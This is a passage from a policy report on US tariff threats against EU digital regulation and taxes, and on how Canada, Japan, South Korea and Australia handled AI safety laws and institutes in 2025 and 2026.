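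Trump also claimed that these rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". This is wrong about the DMA, since one of its gatekeepers is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The complaint about discrimination is harder to dismiss, because five of the seven gatekeepers are American and own nearly all the services that the DMA covers. ITIF, a think tank, accepts in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that the EU has every right to regulate digital markets, but argues that it should expect retaliation if its rules overwhelmingly affect American firms.

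The Commission answers that the DMA's thresholds depend on size, not nationality, and that the largest platforms happen to be American. But legislators chose those thresholds knowing which companies they would cover. Andreas Schwab, the German politician who steered the law through the European Parliament, said in 2021 that it should focus on the five biggest American companies because they caused the biggest problems. That is a reasonable basis for a competition law, but his statement made the American accusation easier to believe.

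On 5 September, within two weeks of Trump's threat, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services. The decision was made under the EU's ordinary competition law, not the DMA, but Trump treated it as part of the same campaign and threatened a Section 301 investigation. According to press reports, Šefčovič had held up the fine for several days because he was waiting for Washington to lower its tariffs on European cars. If so, American pressure delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

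On 24 November, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, met EU trade ministers in Brussels and suggested that the United States would deal with the tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU found a more "balanced" approach to its digital rules. He did not ask the EU to repeal the rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the offer blackmail.

Five days earlier the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Lutnick asked for movement on digital rules in general, and European officials understood him to mean mainly the DSA and DMA, which the Omnibus had left alone. This suggests that the AI Act was not Washington's main grievance. If it had been, Lutnick might have rewarded the proposal or asked the EU to extend the delay to general-purpose models. The proposal to soften the AI Act did not win relief on steel,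 which some in the Commission may have hoped for.

### The fine on X and the threat to European companies

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social media platform X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's sale of blue check marks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches involved a failure to delete posts. Vance nevertheless said that the EU was punishing X for refusing to censor, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the fine an attack on the American people.

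The US Trade Representative's office responded on 16 December in a post on X, saying the United States could impose "fees or restrictions on foreign services" if the EU continued its "discriminatory" measures, TechInformed reported. The office named nine firms as possible targets, including DHL, Spotify, SAP, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral. It said these companies had enjoyed unfettered access to the American market for years, according to *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, a Bloomberg report published in Accounting Today. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the administration was preparing a Section 301 investigation. The Commission replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies".

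Tariffs on goods would not hurt a company like Spotify, which sells a service. By naming individual firms, the Trade Representative also gave influential businesses in France, Germany and elsewhere a reason to ask their governments for concessions. But the list was an odd response to European regulation, because it included companies that already agreed with Washington about at least one European law. Mistral had asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act, and Siemens was campaigning for looser rules on industrial AI.

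The office described the measures it objected to as "lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives". Although the list included an AI company, the office did not name the AI Act. Bloomberg said the dispute was about policies on digital commerce.

### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025 Rubio announced that the United States would bar five Europeans whom he accused of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. The best known was Thierry Breton of France, the EU's commissioner for the internal market until September 2024. The other four lead non-profit groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

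Sarah Rogers, the State Department official responsible for public diplomacy, called Breton the mastermind of the DSA and cited his August 2024 letter to Musk. Breton sent the letter shortly before Musk interviewed Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X. It reminded Musk of the platform's duties under the DSA to limit harmful content. The letter reflected badly on the law because a European regulator appeared to be warning a platform about an interview in an American election. The Commission said at the time that Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with his colleagues.

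Breton was also one of the two commissioners who had presented the AI Act in 2021, and he had promoted it energetically since. The administration banned him over the DSA, although he would have been an obvious choice if it had wanted to punish someone for the AI Act.

The Commission's public decisions show little sign that the bans made its officials more cautious. Macron called the bans intimidation, and the Commission condemned them. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened another DSA investigation into X, over sexual images that users had made with its chatbot Grok. The bans affected the campaigners more. Ahmed, a British citizen with permanent residence in the United States, had to go to court to stop the government from detaining him, and a judge temporarily blocked his detention on 25 December 2025.

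### The Supreme Court's ruling and the trade deal

Trump's tariff threats became harder to carry out on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, does not authorise a president to impose tariffs (EY, 2026). Trump had used that law for his broadest tariffs, including much of the 15 percent tariff agreed at Turnberry. He could use it to announce a tariff within days and for almost any reason, so a threat made on social media over a fine or a tax was immediately credible.

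The administration first imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world. To replace it, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened two wide-ranging Section 301 investigations in March. One concerned excess manufacturing capacity, and USTR (2026) asked the EU, Japan, South Korea and 13 other economies for consultations. The other concerned failures to ban imports made with forced labour. Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming*, told their law firm's clients that the investigations would probably lead to new tariffs on 59 countries and the EU.

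Neither investigation was about digital rules. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* has an incomplete list of cases, which includes one against Brazil on digital trade but none on the EU's digital laws. The administration could have started an investigation of those laws at any time after the February 2025 memorandum. It may have held back because it wanted the EU to ratify the Turnberry deal first, or because it didn't need a slow investigation while it had the emergency tariffs, which the court later struck down.

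The ruling did not affect the tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, which rest on a different law covering threats to national security. The EU still had a reason to keep the deal, because the United States had agreed to limit its tariff on European cars to 15 percent. The European Parliament had paused its work on the deal in January, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, but the EU completed its side of the deal in late June.

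The day after ratification, Trump issued another threat, a 100 percent tariff on any country with a digital services tax, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a narrower warning, aimed at EU countries that were planning new taxes. Both versions of the threat targeted taxation, over which the EU's member states have far more say than the Commission.

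### The Google fine and the call for a Section 301 case

In a July 2026 letter, 25 members of the House of Representatives asked Trump to open a formal investigation of the EU's technology laws. Their complaint centred on the DMA and DSA, which they argued fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 21 July 2026).

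Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It had found that Google favoured its own services in search results and broke the law's "steering" rules, according to Campbell (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*. Those rules require a company such as Google to let app developers direct customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. The Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

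Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe. He predicted that the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" and that the EU would face a substantial tariff "at the earliest possible moment". ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement and said that European policymakers either did not listen or did not care.

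By then the White House had already announced a separate set of double-digit tariffs, on imports from more than 60 countries that it said did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. It announced them on 23 July, the day of the Google fine, but they were not punishment for the fine, since the administration had begun the forced-labour case in March. Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) had reported on 22 July that the EU would accept the new tariffs.

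That case took a little over four months from opening to tariffs. An investigation of the DMA at the same speed would have led to a tariff around the end of November. At that point, however, Politico still listed a case on "digital discrimination" among the investigations to come, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026). Trump had said his July post should serve as notice of an immediate investigation, but his officials had apparently not opened one four months later.

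### The demands of August to October 2026

The American demand that the EU "deliver" on its Turnberry commitments concerned sustainability rules, not digital ones. On 14 August Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, complained about the two sustainability directives named in the joint statement. The directives require large companies to report on their environmental and social impact and to deal with abuses in their supply chains. *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026) reports that the American government said it would take "any actions necessary" against unreasonable burdens on its commerce.

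The EU had already weakened both directives in December 2025, limiting one to the largest companies and postponing its deadline to mid-2029, changes that European businesses and governments had also wanted. Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that the EU had also softened its laws on deforestation and methane, but that people familiar with its position told Reuters it planned no further concessions on either law. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) describes a similarly firm public response.

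In September the United States threatened to retaliate over the EU's next long-term budget, objecting that a proposed competitiveness fund would favour products made in Europe, according to Euronews' *US threatens EU with retaliation over European preference in EU budget* (2026). The dispute was about who receives public money and did not involve any digital law.

In October, Politico reported that the United States had again warned that it would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that the Commission had passed the warning on to member states. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner in Brussels, quoted the report in a social media post. The warning was a harsher version of Lutnick's offer of the previous November. Washington could still use the steel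 tariffs as leverage because the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect them.

### The digital levy

In November 2026 European leaders began to discuss a 3 percent digital services tax, which would annoy the US government much more than the DMA had. António Costa, the president of the European Council, which brings together the member states' leaders, included the tax in his plan for the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, that the lobby group CCIA Europe had urged the leaders to reject it.

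The tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million a year from digital services in the EU, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon would have to pay. Unlike revenue from the existing national taxes, the money would go to the EU budget and could ease pressure on national contributions. The Commission had left a digital levy out of its budget proposal in July 2025, while negotiating with Trump. The omission may have been a concession, though several member states also disliked the idea.

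After the leaders met on 26 November, von der Leyen said that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Macron had wanted such a tax since 2018, and Germany was open to it. Ireland and Malta opposed it, Luxembourg had concerns, the Netherlands was undecided and Sweden objected in principle to new EU-wide taxes. AFP's *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026) also describes divisions among member states. New EU revenue sources need every member state's agreement, so any of these governments could block the tax. EconoTimes gives 2027 as the target for talks on the necessary directive.

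A State Department spokesperson said the United States opposed the proposal. European officials told Politico that many governments had become less afraid of a clash, partly because Trump's party had lost the midterm elections that month. One unnamed diplomat said Europe had little to lose, because much of what it had feared from Washington had already happened and the United States was not letting up.

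The diplomat had identified a weakness in the American approach. A threat gives a government reason to comply only if complying is likely to prevent the punishment. The EU had agreed to a 15 percent tariff, ratified the deal and weakened several environmental laws. Within a month of ratification, it faced a threat over digital taxes, a new tariff over forced labour and another threat over Google. A government that expects tariffs whatever it does may as well pass the digital tax. But this was one frustrated diplomat's view, most governments may not have reasoned this way, and those that opposed the tax had not changed their minds.

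### Which threats the United States carried out

The table covers the main American threats against the EU in this dispute.

| Date | Threat | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Extra tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and laws like the DSA and DMA | Not imposed on the EU over these laws |
| November 2025, renewed October 2026 | No relief from steel tariffs | Digital rules in general, then the DMA | Steel tariffs still in force |
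| December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | EU "lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" | Not imposed |
| December 2025 | Visa bans | The DSA and campaigns against online hate and disinformation | Imposed on five people |
| June 2026 | 100 percent tariff | Digital services taxes | Not imposed |
| July 2026 | Section 301 investigation and a tariff | Fines on American technology companies, including under the DMA | Announced by Trump, but apparently not opened |
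| August 2026 | "Any actions necessary" | Two sustainability directives | No penalty announced |
| September 2026 | Retaliation | Preference for European products in the EU budget | Budget still under negotiation |

The steel tariffs were the most costly of these measures for the EU, but Trump had imposed them before he linked them to digital rules. The United States may have kept them to protect American steelmakers, regardless of what the EU did about Google, so it is hard to say how much enforcing the DMA cost the EU.

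In return for the deal as a whole, the EU dropped its tariffs on American industrial goods, ruled out network fees and announced large purchases of American energy and AI chips. The EU gave up little with some of these promises. Gijs and colleagues judged that the pledge to buy $750 billion of American energy through 2028 had never been realistic, and the Commission had no firm plan for network fees when it ruled them out. The best evidence that the EU conceded anything on digital regulation is the reported delay to the Google fine in September 2025, which lasted only days.

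### Whether the AI Act was ever a formal demand

The American government complained formally about the AI Act in its April 2025 letter and its annual reports on trade barriers, which were separate from the tariff dispute. Neither complaint is known to have come with a specific penalty. In the tariff dispute, none of the threats that named a law or a fine concerned the AI Act.

At most, general wording covered the AI Act. The phrase "unjustified digital trade barriers" could include it, as could Trump's threat against all countries with digital "Rules, or Regulations" and Lutnick's request about digital rules. The talks reported in November 2025 suggest that American negotiators may also have raised the Act in private more often than the public record shows.

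One plausible reason for the difference is money. The Commission had fined American companies under the DMA and the DSA, and member states had collected digital taxes from them for years, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026. If that explanation is right, Washington could take more interest in the AI Act after the first large fine on an American AI company.

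The tariff dispute could still have weakened protection against harm from AI, because the Commission used the DSA, not the AI Act, to investigate X over Grok's sexual images. If the Commission had softened enforcement as Washington wanted, it might have had to drop that case, even though US demands were about free speech and trade.

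## Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, 2025 and 2026

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia each negotiated with the United States alone, without the leverage of a market as large as the EU's. Canada abandoned its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and South Korea promised that its rules for online platforms would not disadvantage American companies. The evidence that US pressure changed these countries' AI safety measures is much weaker. South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026, and Japan passed an AI law that had no penalties, in line with its earlier plans. Canada and Australia gave up on general AI laws, but both had strong domestic reasons.

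### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but left the definition of that term to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would add duties for general-purpose systems, so the law might eventually have covered frontier AI. Bill C-27 was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, which automatically ended the bill.

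Trump took office two weeks later, so his administration cannot have killed the bill. The bill was already unpopular with Canadian technology companies, some of which thought it could be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that critics considered such restrictions untenable for a middle power trying to attract and keep AI firms.

Washington may still have discouraged Canada from trying again. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech, on 10 June, Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on AI's economic benefits. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) reports that he argued the United States and China did not want constraints and that regulating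 alone would be a waste of time for Canada. He did not reject regulation altogether. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* quotes him as saying that he did not want to saddle "the bucking bronco called AI innovation", but did want to stop it kicking people in the face.

Solomon's argument shows that American policy influenced his thinking, but it is not evidence that the United States demanded anything. A Canadian government could have reached the same conclusion under any US president who opposed AI regulation, because most frontier models come from American companies and Canada is a small part of their market.

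#### The digital services tax

The dispute over Canada's digital services tax was a much clearer case of pressure. The 3 percent tax covered revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump ended trade talks because of the tax and said he would announce a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week.

On Sunday the government said it was dropping the tax to support the negotiations and "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement", according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). It hoped to reach the arrangement by 21 July. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said rescinding the tax would allow the talks to make "vital progress", Fortune (2025) reported. Governments rarely link a concession to American pressure so openly.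 Daniel Béland, a political scientist at McGill University in Montreal, told Fortune that Trump had forced Carney to do "exactly what big tech wanted".

Canada got little in return. The talks resumed, but the two governments missed their July target for a deal, and on 1 August Trump raised his tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. He broke off talks again in October, this time over an Ontario government advertisement that criticised tariffs.

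Canada nevertheless completed the repeal on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) repealed the tax retroactively to June 2024, when it had become law, and entitled companies to refunds with interest. The tax authority had collected about C$647 million (US$475 million), according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026).

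By then, the Supreme Court had ended Trump's emergency tariffs on Canada, but tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars remained. A review of the North American trade agreement was also due that July, so Canada still had reasons to avoid a new dispute over the tax.

None of these accounts mentions AI safety among the American demands, and dropping the tax cost Canada revenue but no safety mandate.

#### The safety institute and the 2026 strategy

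Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI and gives advice, but it does not license models. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note for Solomon from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, reports that the institute's grants supported ten new research projects in June 2025. The institute had also begun 13 projects with the National Research Council on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

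The institute also worked with other governments after Trump took office. It signed a C$1 million agreement with Britain's AISI in July 2025 to fund alignment research, and joined tests of how models perform in different languages, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. By then the American and British institutes had both removed "safety" from their names, but Canada's had kept it. Its mandate still included systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight".

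Carney's government published a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, promising another C$50 million to expand the institute, which would track new risks and evaluate models openly. In the strategy, the government also proposed a certification scheme to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products, but did not propose a successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wrote that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation and had deferred many of the hard choices. Solomon had announced much the same policy a year earlier.

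Six days later the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which included duties for providers of AI chatbots. Ministers argued in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action by online services had not kept pace with the harm, particularly to children. Providers would have to reduce the risk of chatbots producing harmful content and be open about when they report a user in crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. A new commission could inspect companies, order them to comply and fine them.

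In September Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose billions of dollars in fines. BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026) reported that penalties under the government's proposals would reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For the largest American companies, 3 percent would amount to billions. The bill had not yet passed, but the government was evidently prepared to risk another dispute with them a year after dropping the tax. The bill's chatbot duties deal with harm to users and would not replace a law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

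Canada became more active internationally on frontier AI in autumn 2026. Solomon, who had played down regulation in 2025, said in September that Canada was "absolutely advocating" with its partners for regulation of AI safety and reliability, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). He and Carney also promoted an international "technology stability" board. On 13 October Canada and Britain agreed to share more information on frontier risks, including through intelligence channels, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) presents the agreement as a continuation of their 2024 partnership.

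Canada was also among the first six governments to sign a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The signatories, which included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised "strict compliance" with safety standards recognised by national authorities, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They mentioned cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. But Canada still had no law setting such standards for frontier models.

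### Japan

Japan's parliament passed its first general law on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025. The law is mainly meant to encourage the technology. It set up an AI headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, and told it to write a national plan for research, use and international cooperation. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government's measures, but White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the act contains no monetary penalties.

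Article 16 of the act still lets Japan's government give guidance or advice to a company that does not meet its obligations and, if necessary, publish the company's name, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*. This pressure could work well on a Japanese company that cares about its reputation and its relations with ministries, but would probably work less well on a foreign developer with little business in Japan. The act does not require either company to test a model before release.

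Japan's cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. This was 17 days after Vance warned governments in Paris against excessive regulation, but the bill's approach predated his warning. In December 2024 a government panel published a draft report that favoured existing laws and voluntary measures wherever possible. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* explains that the act carried out a 2024 white paper's ambition to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country" and was a direct response to low rates of AI adoption and investment.

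Japan had also relied on non-binding AI guidelines for years (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) begins its list of national policies with a set of principles from 2019. For Japan, the AI Promotion Act was a small step towards regulation, since the country previously had no general AI law.

The Government of Japan gave two reasons for the law in its outline: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology. Both chambers of parliament also adopted a non-binding resolution asking for stronger measures against deepfakes and other harmful uses, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. None of these accounts mentions an American request about the bill. The US government may have been pleased with the law, but Japan would very probably have passed a similar one anyway.

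Under the trade deal that Trump announced in July 2025, Japan accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its goods and promised $550 billion of investment in the United States. The joint statement of 4 September covered cars, rice, energy and aircraft but contained no commitment on digital regulation. The two countries already had a digital trade agreement from Trump's first term, which among other things bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, so the United States had less to ask for. Japan also kept a new competition law for smartphone app stores, which applies to Apple and Google and took full effect in December 2025.

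Japan's voluntary safety work expanded after the deal. The government approved guidelines for responsible AI on 19 December 2025 and its first national AI plan four days later. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the plan would enlarge the AI safety institute towards 200 people, about the size of Britain's. On 31 March 2026 two ministries updated their guidelines for business to cover AI agents and robots. These documents set out what the government expects of companies but still impose no fines. Japan was not among the first signatories of the Paris declaration that November, although the Japanese developer Sakana AI was.

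### South Korea

South Korea is the only one of the four with a binding AI law that includes duties for the most advanced systems. The government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, and parliament passed the AI Basic Act the next month. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It also applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains.

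The act has three main sets of duties:

- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label certain AI-generated material.
- Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain how the system reaches its results and provide for human supervision.
- Developers of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

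The third set of duties is the most relevant to frontier AI. The government's decree limits it to systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the Korean duties cover fewer models. If a system is both high-performance and high-impact, its developer must meet both sets of requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

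Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first. This was an exaggeration, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

#### The grace period

The penalties are very low, with fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000). A developer that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. Park (2026) noted that the government would not collect fines in the first year. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported that the grace period would last at least a year and cover investigations as well as fines. Even in December 2026, companies therefore had little reason to fear punishment for breaching their legal duties.

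Critics thought the government had deliberately made the law harmless. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents saying the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which suggested more interest in growth than in supervision.

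The criticism is fair about enforcement, but South Korea did not suspend the duties themselves. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the science ministry rejected calls to postpone them and finalised its decree largely as drafted. A company that wants to follow the law, or whose Korean customers insist on it, has to do so now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American companies to check that they comply before launching an AI product in Korea.

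#### The promise on digital rules

South Korea made its main digital concession while it was preparing the decree. Its outline trade deal with Trump, reached on 30 July 2025, had no terms on digital services. Trump made his 25 August threat against digital taxes and platform rules within hours of meeting South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in the Oval Office. The revised terms in November included a digital clause, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*.

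The United States and South Korea committed in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) to ensure that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services. USTR's *Korea Strategic Trade and Investment Deal* repeats the commitment. The commitment names network usage fees and online platform regulation, which made it more specific than the EU's promise at Turnberry.

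The Online Platform Act, which Lee had promised in his election campaign, was the measure most likely to stall because of the agreement. It would have imposed rules on dominant platforms without waiting for them to abuse their position. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun expected the government and ruling party to put the bill on hold because of the agreement, and reported concerns that consumers would have less choice. The order of events and the wording of the clause are strong evidence of American influence, although Korean technology companies also had reasons to oppose the bill.

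The clause is a less convincing explanation for the AI law's grace period. The science ministry mentioned a possible grace period in its September draft of the decree, two months before the digital clause appeared. Trump had made his general threat by then, so some American influence is possible. But Korean companies also wanted more time, and the ministry did not weaken the main duties after learning of the clause.

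Washington could still use the clause against the AI law, since "digital services" is broad enough to include a chatbot. The law's most vulnerable part may be the requirement that some large foreign companies appoint a representative in Korea, because Korean companies do not need one. The clause has already been used as an argument in another dispute, over the treatment of Coupang, an American-listed retailer that operates mainly in Korea. The US Trade Representative's Section 301 file on that dispute includes the joint fact sheet as an exhibit.

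### Australia

In September 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and users of such systems would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep records, allow for human control and give people a way to challenge decisions. The government also proposed to apply the guardrails to advanced general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee all their uses. It published a similar set of voluntary guardrails at the same time and asked whether to add the mandatory ones to existing laws or write a new AI act.

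Australia's government abandoned the compulsory version on 2 December 2025, when it published its National AI Plan. The government would instead "continue to build on" existing laws, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan* explains that ministers intended to clarify laws that apply to all technologies and publish more guidance for business. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must still obey discrimination and consumer credit laws, but, as in Britain, frontier developers have no general duty to test their models.

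The government had announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November, a week before publishing the plan. The institute would test advanced systems, advise regulators and share information about new risks, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), who study technology law, put its budget at A$30 million and called the decision on guardrails a "major reversal". The institute partly filled a gap, since Australia had no such body when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But its role was to monitor and advise, so it could not replace the guardrails, which would have created legal duties.

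Ministers also dropped plans for a permanent AI advisory body with members from industry, universities and civil society. The 2024 budget had set aside A$21.6 million for it and the existing National AI Centre, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The safety institute was still recruiting in March 2026. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) complained in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the official plan amounted to little more than "a single dot point". By November Australia, like Japan and South Korea, was not among the first governments to sign the Paris declaration.

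The domestic case against the guardrails had been growing for months. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them, lost his post in May 2025. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended that ministers pause work on the guardrails until they had checked whether existing laws were inadequate. Goldenfein and colleagues thought avoiding major legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal of attracting investment in AI and data centres.

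Much of that investment would come from American companies. Amazon alone had promised A$20 billion for Australian data centres in June 2025. As in Britain, it is therefore hard to tell how far the government was seeking American money and how far it was trying to please Washington. But the published accounts of the decision do not mention an American demand, and Washington's trade complaints were mainly about matters such as beef, medicine prices and payments by online platforms to Australian news publishers.

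Australia was also willing to annoy American technology companies with other rules. In November 2025 its parliament required large streaming services to invest in Australian programmes. On 10 December, eight days after the government dropped the guardrails, its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect. These measures were much closer to what Trump complained about than the guardrails were, so the government would probably have been more cautious about them if fear of Washington had been its main reason for dropping the guardrails. But they were more popular with voters than rules for high-risk AI, so the comparison cannot rule out American influence.

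### Trade concessions and AI safety measures compared

The table separates what each country conceded on taxes and online platforms from what it did about AI safety.

| Country | Taxes and platform rules | AI safety measures | Evidence of American influence on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Repealed its digital services tax after Trump ended trade talks | Did not revive its lapsed AI bill; promised more money for its institute; proposed duties for chatbots | Limited: the bill lapsed before Trump took office, but the AI minister cited American opposition to constraints |
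| Japan | No digital commitment in the 2025 trade deal; kept its app store law | Passed an AI law without penalties; planned a larger institute | None found; the approach dates from 2024 or earlier |
| South Korea | Promised not to disadvantage American companies; platform bill expected to stall | Brought its AI law into force on time, with a grace period on fines | Weak: the grace period was under discussion before the digital promise |
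| Australia | Kept its social media ban and added duties for streaming services | Dropped mandatory guardrails and an advisory body; announced an institute | None found; its own economic advisers had recommended a pause |

American pressure worked best on Canada and South Korea, which had the most to lose from tariffs and were offered trade deals in return for concessions. Both countries' concessions were about money and market access. Canada's finance department linked the end of its digital services tax to the trade negotiations, and South Korea wrote its promise into a joint text with the White House.

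Neither Canada nor Australia had passed a general AI law, so Carney and the Australian ministers could drop their predecessors' plans without asking parliament to repeal anything, much as Britain could keep postponing its bill. South Korea's government inherited a law that had already passed, and could soften its enforcement more easily than the duties it imposed. A foreign government that wants to prevent regulation therefore has a better chance before a law passes, but so do domestic companies, which were asking for the same thing.

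All four countries kept, expanded or created a safety institute. The institutes were cheap and companies' cooperation with them was voluntary, so Washington had little to object to. But Canada, Japan and Australia had no law on frontier AI that they could use if American companies refused to give the institutes access to their models.

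## American opposition to global AI governance, 2025 and 2026

Besides making rules at home, the allies had worked together on AI safety through a network of their institutes, a shared scientific report and a series of joint statements. The Trump administration rejected "global governance" of AI at the United Nations (UN), declined to back the second International AI Safety Report and used its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to argue against new AI regulators. But American officials kept working with the allies on methods for testing AI models, and the United States signed joint texts that created no new oversight.

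### The network of institutes

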